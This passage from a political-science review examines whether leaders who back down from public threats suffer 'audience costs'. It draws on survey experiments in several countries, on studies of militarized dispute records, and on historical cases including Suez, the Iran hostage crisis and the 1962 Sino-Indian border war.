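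In the naval base example, the irresolute president bombed the base because a penalty of 6 raised her loss from doing nothing to 16, and she would lose only 15 by bombing. If that penalty divides as Kertzer and Brutger found, about 2.5 of it is for belligerence, and she bears that part even if she bombs. Her loss from bombing is then about 17.5, more than the 16 she loses by doing nothing, so she backs down even though the total penalty is the same.

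*The Generalizability of IR Experiments* repeated the three-way comparison in seven democracies in early 2023, with roughly 2,000 people in each comparison in each country. *The Generalizability of IR Experiments* gives these changes in approval, again on a seven-point scale, with small differences due to rounding:

| Sample | Threatening and fighting, compared with staying out | Backing down, compared with fighting | Backing down, compared with staying out |
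|---|---|---|---|
| United States, original | −0.56 | −0.80 | −1.36 |
| United States, 2023 | +0.38 | −1.02 | −0.64 |
| Brazil | −0.07 | −0.79 | −0.87 |
| Germany | −0.50 | −0.42 | −0.91 |
| India | +0.53 | −0.82 | −0.29 |
| Israel | −0.55 | −0.20 | −0.75 |
| Japan | +0.08 | −0.73 | −0.65 |
| Nigeria | +1.44 | −1.96 | −0.52 |
| All seven countries, 2023 | +0.19 | −0.85 | −0.66 |

People in every country thought less of a leader who backed down than of one who stayed out or one who fought. This is strong evidence that the basic reaction is not peculiar to Americans. The overall penalty was 0.66, about half the original American figure and about a third of the standard deviation of the approval scores, which measures how widely individual answers vary.

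Reactions to belligerence differed so much that the average across countries was indistinguishable from zero. Germans and Israelis punished it, while Indians and Nigerians rewarded it. A Nigerian leader who had already made a threat would lose almost two points by backing down instead of fighting, more than a leader in any other country studied. An Israeli leader in the same position would lose only 0.20 points. Yet Nigeria had one of the smallest total penalties, so its leaders would seem hardly bound on Tomz's measure.

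Americans punished belligerence in the original experiment but rewarded it in 2023. *The Generalizability of IR Experiments* raises the possibility that the war in Ukraine made intervention more attractive to people reading about one country invading another. If Velians divided their penalty of 6 as Americans did in 2023, the president would gain about 3.6 in approval by carrying out her threat. Her loss from bombing would then be only 11.4, and the threat would bind her by a comfortable margin. How strongly a given threat binds a leader may therefore depend on current events.

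Much of the variation comes from differences between hawks, who are readier to support military force, and doves, who are more reluctant. In the 2023 data, belligerence lowered approval among doves and raised it among hawks. Yet the total penalty for an empty threat, which combines the reactions to belligerence and to backing down, hardly varied with hawkishness when the countries were pooled. Hawks must therefore have reacted more strongly to the retreat. The two groups can be equally displeased with the same president, doves partly because she made the threat and hawks because she retreated from it. A poll taken after she backed down would show a large penalty in both groups, but only the hawks would have thought better of her for fighting.

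Hawkishness does not fully explain how people view belligerence. The Israeli respondents were fairly hawkish but still disliked it, perhaps because they saw little reason for their country to intervene in a distant dispute.

If people disliked inconsistency in itself, they would also punish a leader who promised to stay out of a war and then joined it. Levy and colleagues (2015) reported such a penalty for "backing in" as well as one for backing out. *Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs?* (2022) repeated their experiment in the summer of 2021 and confirmed only the penalty for backing out. Respondents supported a president who broke a promise to stay out as much as one who had been consistent. One repetition cannot establish which result is typical, but part of the inconsistency cost may be a dislike of inaction after a threat. If so, a leader who had publicly ruled out force would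 be freer to change course than one who had promised to use it.

### Whether voters care about reputation

Tomz's respondents talked about credibility, but people may disapprove of an empty threat without caring much about their country's reputation. William Nomikos and Nicholas Sambanis examined this in *What is the mechanism underlying audience costs?* (2019) with a placebo test, which repeats an experiment where the supposed cause should be absent. Some Americans read about an American president in a crisis, and others read about the leader of a named foreign country. If people punish empty threats to protect their own country's reputation, Americans should have no reason to punish a foreign leader for one.

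Nomikos (2019), in *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don't Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy*, reports that Americans disapproved of leaders who backed down, regardless of the leaders' nationality. The approval gap between staying out and backing down was smaller for foreign leaders, but almost entirely because respondents approved less of foreign leaders who stayed out. They were not much more forgiving of foreign leaders who broke their word. Nomikos concludes that respondents generally dislike inconsistent politicians, and that the standard experiment triggers this dislike whatever the subject.

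The placebo test is strong evidence that the penalty does not come entirely from respondents' concern for their own country, but it is weaker evidence against the reputation account. An American asked to judge a French president may consider what was good for France and disapprove because he damaged French credibility. To distinguish this from a simple dislike of broken promises, researchers would have to ask respondents how they thought the retreat had affected the country's standing.

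Nomikos and Sambanis argue that competence matters more. They define it as a leader's ability to achieve the outcome the audience wants or expects, which is close to Smith's explanation. In their account, respondents to the standard vignette have to guess why the president stayed out or backed down. Someone who reads that the president made no threat may assume he had a good reason to stay out, while someone who reads about a failed threat may assume he misjudged the enemy. The two groups are then judging presidents who differ in how competent they seem, as well as in whether they kept their word.

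To reduce this problem, they told some respondents whether the president's Pentagon advisers expected an intervention to succeed. When respondents thought it would, they approved less of a president who stayed out, so backing down from a threat caused a smaller further drop in approval. Nomikos reports that perceived incompetence accounted for a 28 percent drop in approval, far more than inconsistency did.

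Voters' motive for punishing a leader affects which threats the leader can safely abandon. If voters mainly punish failure to get the result they want, a leader can safely drop a threat that they never wanted carried out. Nomikos applied this to President Trump's threats against Iran in 2019, when a poll found that only 12 percent of Americans favoured a preemptive attack. He predicted that voters would not punish inconsistent or belligerent talk that did not end in war.

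That prediction goes further than the other experiments support. Doves, the people least eager for war, also disapproved of empty threats, partly because they disliked the threat itself. A president who threatens an unpopular war may therefore lose approval whether or not he backs down. But Nomikos is right that this loss would do little to make the threat believable, because fighting the war would not win the approval back.

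### Whether people in the rival country expect it

A penalty for backing down, however large, helps deterrence only if the rival expects it. In *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary*, Takei, Moon and Imada (2026) examined this by reversing the usual roles and putting Americans in the rival's position. In October 2025, they asked 1,404 Americans about a dispute set in 2035, in which a foreign country objects to an American military base in a neighbouring state. The foreign leader either makes no threat or threatens to remove the base by force, depending on the version. In both versions, the United States says it will keep the base, and the foreign country does nothing.

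Respondents then judged whether the people of the foreign country would approve of their leader. The share who expected approval was 28.6 percentage points lower after the empty threat. Takei and colleagues found no significant difference between a democratic and a dictatorial challenger. Respondents evidently understood that people elsewhere might punish an empty threat, even where citizens cannot vote the leader out.

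Before they learned how the dispute ended, respondents also judged whether the foreign country would attack if the Americans stayed. The threat raised the share who thought an attack likely by 21.8 percentage points when the country was a democracy and 23.7 points when it was a dictatorship. This does not show that the expected punishment made the threat credible, because the comparison was with a leader who made no threat at all. Respondents may have taken the threat as a sign of how much the leader cared about the base or how much his country's reputation abroad was at stake. A better test would compare a public threat with a private one.

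The result also concerns ordinary citizens, but officials decide how to respond to a real threat. Takei and colleagues defend surveying citizens by citing earlier research in which members of Israel's parliament mostly judged resolve as the American public did. But historians of the Cuban missile crisis have found little sign that Khrushchev considered Kennedy's domestic position. Survey respondents have to think about the foreign public when they are asked about it, but a foreign leader in a crisis may not.

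### Whether survey answers predict a political cost

Snyder and Borghard object that the evidence for audience costs comes largely from simulated crises. Respondents read a vignette that describes the threat, the failure to act and the outcome within a few sentences. They have nothing else to pay attention to, and they give their opinion immediately. A real voter might hear the threat on the evening news, forget it over the following months, and then see a report about the rival's latest move that doesn't mention the threat. The experiments therefore test only what people think when the threat was clear and they noticed that the leader failed to carry it out.

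Defenders of the experiments can reply that experiments are meant to isolate one step. Opposition politicians and journalists also have reasons to remind voters of a broken promise, and television clips can show the threat and the retreat side by side, much as a vignette does. The vignette is therefore fairly realistic when the president's opponents succeed in shaping how voters see the retreat, but unrealistic when the president has a plausible excuse. Experiments that supply an excuse find that approval falls less.

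The president in the "stay out" version may also lose less approval than he would in real life. He announces that the crisis is not America's business, and no one in the story disagrees. If Snyder and Borghard are right that voters care about national honour whether or not the leader has made a threat, a president who stays silent may lose nearly as much approval as one who threatens and does nothing. The penalty for breaking a promise would then be smaller than the experiments suggest.

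Snyder and Borghard also observed that in the rare cases where domestic audience costs arise, the public usually favours a hard line already and has pressed the leader to make the threat. The survey results are consistent with this, since hawks are the most inclined to prefer fighting to backing down. But a leader with a hawkish public might have acted even without making the threat.

A leader who loses approval can also still win the next election. Tomz's 16 points measured disapproval of how a president handled one crisis, and a voter may disapprove of that but still vote for him because of the economy. The crisis may also be years old by the next election. Tomz (2009) writes that the credibility of threats depends partly on how vulnerable the leader is to domestic audience costs, and an unpopular leader isn't necessarily vulnerable to them.

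Disapproval would matter less if it came only from people who would never have voted for the president. *Is There a Trump Effect?* tested this by asking Americans about named presidents, including Donald Trump, instead of an anonymous one. Respondents did not divide along party lines when they punished an empty threat. At least some of the disapproval therefore comes from people whose support a president might need, although a survey cannot show whether they would vote differently.

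A president also needs approval between elections, to hold the party together and get laws passed. And in deciding whether to fight, how the outcomes compare matters more than the absolute number of votes at stake. Unlike Tomz, Trager measured approval after every outcome of a crisis, including war, using two large survey experiments. Such measurements can show whether backing down or fighting would hurt a president's popularity more, without an estimate of how many votes a point of approval is worth.

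But a president weighs more than popularity when deciding whether to go to war. The 15 that Velia's president would lose by bombing the base includes lives, money and the danger of a wider conflict, and none of the experiments measures how much approval she would give up to avoid them. If she would accept an 8-point fall in approval to avoid war, an audience cost of that size does not bind her.

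## Do threats work better when the leader can be punished?

A survey can show how much approval a leader would lose by backing down, but not whether that prospect would make a rival give way. Researchers have used records of past disputes to study how rivals respond. If Fearon was right that democracies have stronger domestic audiences, their threats should meet less resistance than threats by other states.

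### Democracies in the dispute record

In an early study from 1996, Joe Eyerman and Robert Hart found that crises between two democracies went through fewer stages of escalation than other crises, as one would expect if each government could quickly tell what the other intended. They acknowledged that the reason may instead be that democracies consider it illegitimate to threaten each other.

Partell and Palmer (1999), in *Audience costs and interstate crises*, examined which side came out ahead in militarized disputes and found strong support for Fearon's model. Gartzke and Lupu, in *Still Looking for Audience Costs*, summarise the finding as showing that democratic leaders are less likely to back down. But Partell and Palmer also found that the balance of military strength tended to affect the outcome, whereas Fearon's model implies that it should have no direct effect once a crisis has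 begun.

Neither result rules out that democracies differ for some reason unrelated to threats. In *Do Democratic Institutions Constrain or Inform?*, Schultz (1999) therefore looked for a prediction that differs between two common views of democracy. If elections mainly make war politically dangerous, Dorran should doubt that Velia's elected president will carry out her threat and resist it more. If democratic institutions mainly reveal what a government intends, Dorran should take her threat more seriously and resist it less.

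Schultz examined 1,654 disputes between 1816 and 1980 from a catalogue of militarized disputes, in which one state threatened, displayed or used force against another. He counted the target as resisting if it also threatened, displayed or used force. After controlling for military power, alliances, shared borders and the type of demand, he found that targets were almost 25 percent less likely to resist a democracy than a non-democracy, about the same as the difference between facing a major power and a minor one. The difference did not depend on whether the target was also a democracy, so a shared dislike of threats among democracies cannot easily explain it.

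That estimate leaves out disputes during the two world wars. When Schultz included them, the effect shrank and he could no longer distinguish it from zero.

Even the stronger result doesn't show that audience costs are responsible, because Schultz had a different explanation, which doesn't require voters to punish a leader for backing down. Suppose Velia's president threatens to bomb the naval base, and the leader of the opposition wants her job. If the war would be unpopular, he can win votes by opposing it, and Dorran's government will hear him do so. If it would be popular, he has reason to support her, and Dorran's government will see that even her rival favors fighting. A president who lacks public support cannot easily hide it, so she will make fewer threats, and those she does make are more likely to be genuine.

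Both explanations imply that democracies meet less resistance, but they have different implications for how often democracies make threats. In Schultz's model, a government whose intentions are fully visible makes fewer threats because it cannot bluff, while a government with larger audience costs makes more because it expects its opponent to give way.

Democracies may also choose disputes that are easier to win. Gibler and Hutchison (2011), in *Territorial Issues, Audience Costs, and the Democratic Peace*, point out that democracies rarely have territorial disputes, which matter greatly to both sides and often lead to war. Democratic leaders can therefore choose more carefully when to stake their reputations. Schultz had controlled for whether the initiator was demanding territory, which removes some of this difference. But within each type of dispute, democracies could still have chosen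 opponents that were weaker or cared less about the issue.

### Disputes that contain no threat

*The Illusion of Democratic Credibility*, by Alexander Downes and Todd Sechser (2012), raised a more basic objection. It examined the disputes behind the earlier findings and found that most did not contain a relevant threat. If a Dorran patrol boat fires on a Velian one without warning and Velia does not respond, the data show a dispute that the target did not resist, even though nobody had made a demand or staked a reputation on carrying out a threat. Schultz's figures suggest the same problem, since the initiator made no demand for change in about 27 percent of his cases. He obtained similar results without those cases, but the remaining ones may not all involve threats either, because a state can want change without threatening force to get it.

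Another problem is that the data count a target as resisting only if it takes military action. Suppose Velia threatens to bomb the base, and Dorran keeps building without moving a single soldier. The threat has failed, but the data record the same result as if Dorran had abandoned the base. Schultz acknowledged that a target that took no military action might still have responded in some other way.

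Downes and Sechser examined 210 threats made between 1918 and 2001, in which one state demanded that another change its conduct and threatened force if it refused. Targets were no more likely to comply when the threat came from a democracy than when it came from another kind of state.

This is better evidence than the earlier studies provide, because it concerns actual threats and whether they worked. It applies less directly to red lines, because the threats in the collection were meant to make a target give something up or change course, while a red line is usually meant to stop a rival from acting. If a red line succeeds, there may be no crisis to record.

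### Why recorded punishments are too small

A more direct approach would be to look at what happened to leaders who backed down, but the selection effect distorts that record.

Suppose 300 leaders are each considering a threat they might later want to abandon. They differ only in how much approval they would lose by backing down.

| Approval lost by backing down | Leaders | Leaders who make the threat | Leaders who back down |
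|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 100 | 60 | 30 |
| 8 points | 100 | 30 | 6 |
| 20 points | 100 | 10 | 0 |

These leaders face an average audience cost of 10 points, but a historian can observe a loss only for the 36 who backed down. Thirty of them lost 2 points and six lost 8, so the recorded average is 3.

Comparisons between countries are also distorted. Suppose the leaders in the top row are autocrats and the others are democrats. Democrats then face an average audience cost of 14 points, and autocrats face a cost of 2. Among leaders who backed down, the average is 8 for democrats and 2 for autocrats, so the observed difference is 6 points, half the actual difference of 12.

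The distortion can occur even if leaders with high audience costs make as many threats as other leaders. If all 100 leaders in the bottom row threatened force and followed through, none would back down, and the recorded average would still be 3.

*Looking for Audience Costs* (Schultz 2001) is the standard statement of the problem. Researchers can detect how audience costs affect a leader's survival only when the leader incurs them, but the chance of incurring them depends on their size. Using a formal model and simulated data, Schultz showed that direct tests will understate both the average audience cost and the difference between types of government. The rival's behaviour adds to the distortion because, as Takei and colleagues note, a government facing an opponent with high audience costs should be more willing to make concessions before a crisis begins. Some of that opponent's easiest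 successes are therefore missing from the crisis data.

This defence makes the theory hard to test. Nobody would observe a punishment if audience costs did not exist, or if they were so large that leaders never backed down. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco report that some researchers have called audience costs the "dark matter" of political science for this reason. Gartzke and Lupu, who are ambivalent about the theory, concede that critics can rightly count the difficulty of testing it as evidence against it.

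The objection is sound when someone cites the absence of punished leaders as support for the theory. But the theory can still be tested, because leaders who face higher audience costs should stand firm more often and meet less resistance from opponents. Downes and Sechser found no such advantage for democracies.

### Estimating costs that leaders avoided

Structural estimation is another way to address the selection effect. It infers audience costs from leaders' choices, much as one could estimate how much drivers dislike a toll from how far they go to avoid it, without seeing anyone pay. Researchers model disputes as a game that governments might be playing, then search for the audience costs that would make the recorded choices most likely.

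*Detecting Audience Costs in International Disputes* (Kurizaki and Whang 2015) used this method to estimate both the audience costs that leaders incurred and those they avoided. It found that leaders in various kinds of regime faced audience costs, and that democratic leaders faced larger ones. But according to Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco, the study covered only 1919 to 1939 and assumed that a country's audience cost was a linear function of its democracy score, so two countries with the same score had to have the same cost.

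Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco dropped this assumption and gave each country its own audience cost. In their game, two governments choose every month between peaceful, threatening and warlike actions, considering how the other is likely to act in future. A government incurs its audience cost if it de-escalates while its opponent keeps the dispute going. They fitted the game to monthly data on 179 pairs of countries from 1993 to 2007. The estimate of a country's audience cost comes mostly from its record of starting disputes and backing down from them.

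The method allowed for governments to benefit from backing down, but every estimate was a penalty. Most of the ten largest were for democracies, and democracies had larger audience costs on average than autocracies, but there were many exceptions. Belarus and Turkmenistan had large audience costs, while South Korea's were similar to North Korea's. Israel's and India's were moderate for democracies. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco suggest that voters in a country with a dangerous rival give their leaders more freedom to retreat from a costly war. If so, a democratic leader's red line may be least binding against the long-standing rivals that leaders most want to deter.

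They then calculated how behaviour would change if a country's audience cost rose. Looking at each pair from both sides, they found that:

- the country would stand firm more often in 78 percent of cases;
- its opponent would back down more often in 75 percent;
- the country would start disputes more often in 81 percent;
- its opponent would start them less often in 84 percent.

The country starts more disputes because its leader can count on standing firm. Schultz's model predicted this for audience costs but not for a fully visible government. Higher audience costs for both countries would still make peace more likely in 80 percent of pairs, because each would be more reluctant to challenge the other.

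These percentages describe how governments would behave if they were playing this particular game. The estimated cost covers anything that makes a government worse off for retreating first, which could include damage to its reputation abroad, whether or not it made a public threat. The estimates are good evidence that retreating is costly and that the cost varies between countries, but they don't show how much of it comes from breaking a promise.

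### Autocrats who can be removed

In 2008, Jessica Weeks argued that most autocrats, like elected leaders, face people who can punish them, usually senior figures in the ruling party, the army or the royal family. This makes an autocrat's threats credible only if these people can act together against him and have reason to do so. They must also think backing down from a threat is worse than conceding without making one, and foreign governments must be able to see that the leader is at risk.

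The Soviet Union after Stalin met these conditions. Khrushchev did not control the secret police, and the colleagues who removed him in 1964 secured its cooperation first. Nearly all of them kept their posts afterwards, so they had little reason to protect him. Members of Argentina's junta removed three of its leaders between 1976 and 1983. Kim Il Sung of North Korea was much safer. He once purged 17 of the 26 members of his Politburo, and he filled senior posts with relatives, whose careers depended on his survival.

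Weeks tested the argument on disputes between 1946 and 1999, using Schultz's measure of resistance. When she grouped all autocracies together, democracies met less resistance, as Schultz had found. That advantage largely disappeared when she separated autocracies by type. Targets had about a 27 percent chance of resisting a democracy, and the same chance of resisting a single-party state or a monarchy run by an extended ruling family. The chance was about 37 percent for military regimes, though she could not rule out that they did as well as democracies. It was highest for regimes dominated by one person, at 48 percent. For new democracies it was 44 percent, perhaps because foreigners could not yet tell whether their leaders would obey the new rules.

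Another possible explanation is that dictators who fear a coup keep their armies weak, so other states have less reason to heed their threats. Weeks thought this unlikely, because a state's share of military strength did not predict resistance in disputes started by other kinds of regime. A more serious problem is that she used the same dispute data as Schultz. If most of those disputes contain no relevant threat, low resistance to single-party states is no better evidence of credible threats than low resistance to democracies.

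Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco provide some separate support, since they also estimated smaller audience costs for regimes dominated by one person than for democracies. But Belarus and Turkmenistan, where a single ruler held most of the power during those years, do not fit the pattern. Weeks's findings and the structural estimates both count against the assumption that an autocrat can abandon a threat freely.

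### Whether China's leaders can back down

In China, senior members of the ruling party might punish a leader, and the public can protest in the streets although it cannot vote him out. Weiss (2013), in *Authoritarian Signaling, Mass Audiences, and Nationalist Protest in China*, argues that nationalist protests help Chinese leaders show foreign governments that they are vulnerable at home. Allowing protests is dangerous for the government, but suppressing them also does it harm. When it lets crowds demonstrate against Japan, it is therefore taking a visible risk, because it may find compromise harder afterwards.

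Experiments in China suggest that the public objects to some empty threats. In *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises*, Weiss and Dafoe (2019) presented Chinese citizens with a hypothetical dispute in one experiment and reminded them of recent events in another. Respondents disapproved more of inaction when their government had explicitly threatened force. But they approved of vague threats that the government did not carry out, which Weiss and Dafoe call bluster.

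This difference gives Chinese leaders a reason to talk tough without saying exactly what they will do. It also means that a foreign government cannot assume the Chinese public would punish them for dropping an angry but vague warning, since the warning itself may have been popular. A warning that specifies military action is more informative.

Chinese leaders can also reduce disapproval of a retreat by how they explain it. Weiss and Dafoe found that approval rose when the government presented restraint now as a way to succeed later. Appeals to China's history of injustice at the hands of foreigners also increased approval of a diplomatic approach, though one might expect reminders of past humiliation to make people less willing to compromise.

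Quek and Johnston (2017), in *Can China Back Down?*, compared several ways out of a hypothetical conflict with Japan. Their survey, conducted in China in 2015, tested five:

- threatening economic sanctions instead of using force;
- appealing to China's identity as a peaceful nation;
- pointing to the harm that war would do to China's development;
- accepting mediation by the United Nations;
- backing down in the face of American military threats.

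All but the last raised approval of the leadership. American threats could instead make the public more hostile and a retreat harder. A foreign government that publicly threatens China may therefore make it harder for Chinese leaders to grant the concession it wants. Slantchev saw this danger in blunt threats generally.

People living under an authoritarian government may be reluctant to say in a survey that they disapprove of it. This makes the absolute level of approval unreliable, but it matters less for comparisons between versions of a story, provided that respondents were equally cautious about each. The surveys don't show whether public disapproval would harm a Chinese leader politically. His rivals could use it against him, though a leader secure in the party might ignore it.

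### Whether rivals distinguish between leaders

If democracies have no advantage in making threats, this could be because their rivals do not expect elected leaders to suffer more for backing down. Takei and colleagues examined this possibility in an experiment on how Americans judge a foreign leader who threatens a US base. They described the leader's country as either a democracy or a dictatorship. They also varied its military strength, its motives and whether it was in Europe or the Middle East, so that people would not simply imagine a European democracy and a Middle Eastern dictatorship.

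An empty threat lowered the share of respondents who expected the leader's own people to approve by 27.1 percentage points for the democracy and 30.0 points for the dictatorship. With about 350 people in each of the four groups, the experiment could have missed a real gap of several points, but it found no evidence that Americans expected the democratic leader to lose more approval.

The wording of the question may explain part of this result. Respondents judged whether people would approve of their leader, not whether he would lose office or change his policy. Citizens of a dictatorship can be just as angry about an empty threat but unable to punish the leader for it. Weeks's argument is about the ability to punish, and it implies that a lone dictator should have the least to fear.

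Takei and colleagues cite Keren Yarhi-Milo's 2014 finding that experienced leaders relied more on their existing beliefs and intuitions than on signals from their adversaries. They also cite an earlier experiment by Quek on sunk costs, in which more resolved people paid more to signal their resolve, but recipients did not find their threats more credible.

Chubb (2024), in *Chinese Nationalism, PRC Resolve, and Crisis Escalation*, surveyed a group closer to government advisers, 799 international affairs experts in countries including Japan, South Korea, India and Australia. They gave their views on an imagined crisis between China and their own country, before and after Beijing went public in the scenario by issuing a threat, leading a wave of online outrage and allowing street protests. Afterwards they thought it considerably more likely that China would use force, impose economic punishment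 and refuse to back down. A large majority considered Chinese public opinion a significant factor.

These experts evidently believed that an authoritarian government could face pressure from its own public. Because the threat, the online campaign and the protests came together, the survey cannot show how much the threat would have achieved alone. Believing more strongly in China's resolve did not generally make the experts favour concessions. Chubb reports that their policy preferences mostly shifted against Beijing's interests.

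## What the record of real crises shows

Surveys and dispute records don't show what leaders were thinking when they decided whether to fight. Minutes, memoirs and recordings sometimes reveal this, and in 2001 Schultz suggested using them to check whether fear of a domestic penalty had shaped particular crises. Snyder and Borghard did this in 2011, as did the historian Marc Trachtenberg in *Audience Costs: An Historical Analysis* in 2012. Both studies found little evidence of audience costs.

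### Four assumptions and a smoking gun

According to Snyder and Borghard, audience costs can decide a crisis only if four things are true:

1. Leaders want to lock themselves in rather than keep their options open.
2. Citizens care a great deal whether a leader's deeds match his threats, whatever they think of the policy.
3. The penalty for an empty threat is large even apart from the damage that looking weak would do anyway.
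4. The threatened government understands this penalty and expects it to decide what the leader does.

They doubt all four. They dispute the idea that leaders try to lock themselves in, citing a 1977 study of twentieth-century crises by Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing. The study found no threat that committed a government to something it was not already committed to. Leaders usually warned of "grave consequences" without saying what these would be. Those who issued a plain ultimatum had almost always decided to fight already, and some wanted an excuse for it. This caution makes sense because a leader early in a crisis is still finding out how far the other side will go, and committing himself before he knows may lead to a war he could have avoided.

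Schelling remarked of the damage from looking weak that someone who declines a public invitation to play chicken has already played. The political scientist Robert Jervis found that people tend to see an opponent as more united than it is, and to explain its conduct by its character rather than the pressures on it. A threatened government that thinks this way will pay little attention to a president's trouble with voters.

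The claim that citizens care about consistency is hard to test because hawks resent a retreat whether or not the leader made a threat. Snyder and Borghard therefore looked for a "smoking gun," their term for a public that opposed military action before the threat and then punished the leader for not carrying it out. They found no clear case. Their test is demanding, because it would miss a hawkish public that punished a retreat more severely because the leader had broken a promise.

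They chose their cases from a standard catalogue of international crises, covering the years since 1945, for which opinion polls are often available. They coded the 54 American crises by how clear the threat was and how the crisis ended, and surveyed those of other democracies less formally. For close study, they picked the crises that should fit the theory best, those with either a clear ultimatum, preferably with a show of force, or visible domestic pressure on the leader to stand firm. They read polls, speeches and newspapers from before, during and after each one.

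### Suez, 1956

Snyder and Borghard consider the Suez crisis the clearest case of an unambiguous threat. In July 1956 the Egyptian president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, nationalised the Suez Canal, which a British- and French-owned company had run. The British prime minister, Anthony Eden, and his French counterpart, Guy Mollet, decided to retake it by force if necessary and secretly arranged for Israel to invade Egypt and give them a pretext.

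Israel attacked Egypt on October 29. Britain and France then gave Israel and Egypt twelve hours to pull their forces back ten miles from the canal, and demanded that Egypt let British and French troops occupy positions along it. Britain and France said that if either country refused, they would intervene in "whatever strength may be necessary to secure compliance". Nasser refused. British and French aircraft bombed Egyptian airfields, and a few days later their troops took a small area at the northern end of the canal. The Soviet Union threatened missile attacks on London and Paris. The United States threatened to cut off Britain's access to dollars when the pound was already in trouble. On November 6, a week after the ultimatum, Britain and France declared a cease-fire and began to withdraw.

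British voters had broadly supported the government's handling of the dispute over the summer, when it was freezing Egyptian funds and strengthening its forces in the Mediterranean. Most of them did not want a war. The Gallup polls that Snyder and Borghard collected show how opinion moved:

| 1956 | Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| September | Should Britain threaten to send troops unless Egypt accepts its proposals? | 34% | 49% |
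| November 1–2 | Is Britain right to take military action? | 37% | 44% |
| December | Was Britain right to take military action? | 49% | 36% |
| December | Was it right to accept the cease-fire? | 53% | 34% |

On November 10 and 11, a few days after the retreat, 53 percent of poll respondents agreed with Eden's handling of the Middle East. His government easily survived a confidence vote in December. Eden resigned in January because of his health, though some hawkish Conservatives may have gently encouraged him to go. His party increased its majority at the next election. Labour attacked him for using force rather than for retreating, and its attacks had begun when he issued the ultimatum. The fifteen Conservatives who abstained in the confidence vote had wanted a harder line from the beginning.

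The share of French respondents satisfied with Mollet rose from 29 percent before the crisis to 39 percent the following March. Most of the French public had not wanted a war, and the minority who did could blame the British for stopping first.

Suez is strong evidence that voters who dislike a war will forgive a leader for abandoning it. Only a third of the public wanted Eden to fight on, so he would probably have lost support by doing so, though no poll can show how popular he would have been. Suez is less useful as evidence about lock-in, because Britain and France had planned their attack before they issued the ultimatum and so were not using it to bind themselves.

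British forces also fought for several days, and some voters may have thought that this fulfilled the threat. Snyder and Borghard reply that nobody in Britain argued this, and that in Tomz's experiment a president who took limited military steps before retreating lost more approval than one who only made a threat. But Eden could say he was deferring to President Eisenhower, an excuse the presidents in Tomz's stories did not have.

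Nasser seems to have taken British politics into account, though not in the way Fearon's theory requires. His adviser Mohammed Heikal recalled that Nasser had planned to go into hiding and fight a guerrilla war, but dropped the plan after seeing film of a mass antiwar rally in Trafalgar Square. This fits Schultz's explanation of democratic threats better, because open opposition at home weakened Eden's threats.

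### Carter and the hostages in Iran

President Carter lost office after failing to carry out a threat. Iranian students seized the American embassy in Tehran in November 1979 and held its staff hostage. The following April, Carter announced new sanctions and said that if they failed, the only next step he could see was "some sort of military action". A week later he sent a rescue mission, which he had to abort, and he used no force after that. In November 1980 he lost the presidential election to Ronald Reagan, who had taken a harder line.

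The polls are evidence against an audience cost, because the public had turned toward tougher action before Carter threatened force. Americans were patient at first. In late November 1979, 70 percent opposed bombing Iran's main oil terminal even if the hostages went on trial, and by early December Carter's overall approval had risen from 32 to 61 percent. By January, 58 percent thought he should have taken stronger action. In early April, still before the threat, 77 percent said it had been a big mistake not to give Iran an ultimatum within the first 72 hours.

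Snyder and Borghard searched American newspapers for the whole crisis and found no direct complaint that Carter's actions towards Iran had fallen short of his threats, though people called him weak and incompetent. No pollster asked whether they minded the broken threat, so it may have added to their anger. It cannot have caused the decline that came before it. Only 8 percent of voters said the hostages were the main influence on their choice, and many were also unhappy about the economy.

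An earlier warning in the same crisis looks more like a red line. In November 1979 the administration told Iran, partly in private, that the consequences would be "extremely grave" if it harmed the hostages or put them on trial, and it sent an aircraft carrier to the region. Iran did neither. Gary Sick, who worked on Carter's National Security Council staff, thought Iran's leaders had received the threat and believed it. Snyder and Borghard attribute the difference to the size of the demand, since leaving the hostages unharmed was a much smaller concession than releasing them. Publicity does not seem to have helped, because the warning that worked was the more private one.

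Some successful threats also had little public support. Fearon had cited Clinton's preparations to invade Haiti in 1994 as an example of a leader creating audience costs, but only 31 percent of Americans supported the intervention. Opponents on the Haitian dockside shouted "Mogadishu!" to remind Clinton that he had given up in Somalia. Haiti's leaders still gave in, with an American invasion force close by. Audience costs could explain this only if Clinton would have been penalized more at home for calling off the invasion than for carrying it out, and Haiti's leaders knew this.

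### Nehru and the border with China

The border war between India and China in 1962 looks like a better example of a democratic leader trapped by his own words. In September 1959 the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, published his diplomatic correspondence with China about their disputed frontier. Indians had not known of the dispute and were furious with China. Nehru is said to have told a colleague that if he gave up the territory, "I shall no longer be Prime Minister of India". Both sides refused to compromise, India pushed its troops forward, and in October 1962 China attacked and drove them out.

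Snyder and Borghard argue that Nehru would have taken this course anyway. He held hawkish views throughout and wrongly expected India to prevail. He ordered the decisive troop movements at the end of 1960, when public interest in the border had died down. Indians opposed concessions because they thought China was the aggressor, not because their prime minister had given his word.

In *Audience Costs Theory and Its Audiences*, a longer version of his reply to Trachtenberg, Slantchev reads the same events as support for the theory. In his account, the opposition forced Nehru to publish the letters, and the outcry then made him refuse concessions he might have granted in private. China concluded that he was committed to conceding nothing and attacked to show him that this was foolish.

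Part of the disagreement is about what counts as an audience cost. Slantchev suggests that a leader can create one by persuading the public that a firm policy is right. If he later retreats, people punish him for acting against the national interest, whether or not they care that he contradicted himself. Fearon's model requires the penalty to grow as a crisis goes on, and Slantchev knows of no other explanation for why it would. This account plausibly fits Nehru's case. But this kind of penalty depends on months of argument and public anger, so a leader who announces a limit on television and then moves on to other business would create little of it.

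### Trachtenberg's great-power crises

Trachtenberg studied an older and broader set of cases. *Audience costs (Week 7)*, a set of course notes that quotes his article at length, lists twelve crises between 1875 and 1962. They include the Anglo-French confrontation at Fashoda on the Nile, two crises over Morocco before the First World War, Hitler's moves into the Rhineland and against Czechoslovakia, and the Cold War crises over Berlin and Cuba. Each involved great powers, at least one of them a democracy, and ended without war.

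That last condition lets a historian ask why one side gave way. But Fearon's model predicts war when both leaders have committed themselves too publicly to back down, and Trachtenberg's selection leaves out every crisis that ended in war. His cases can therefore show whether audience costs help leaders win crises, but not whether they push leaders into wars.

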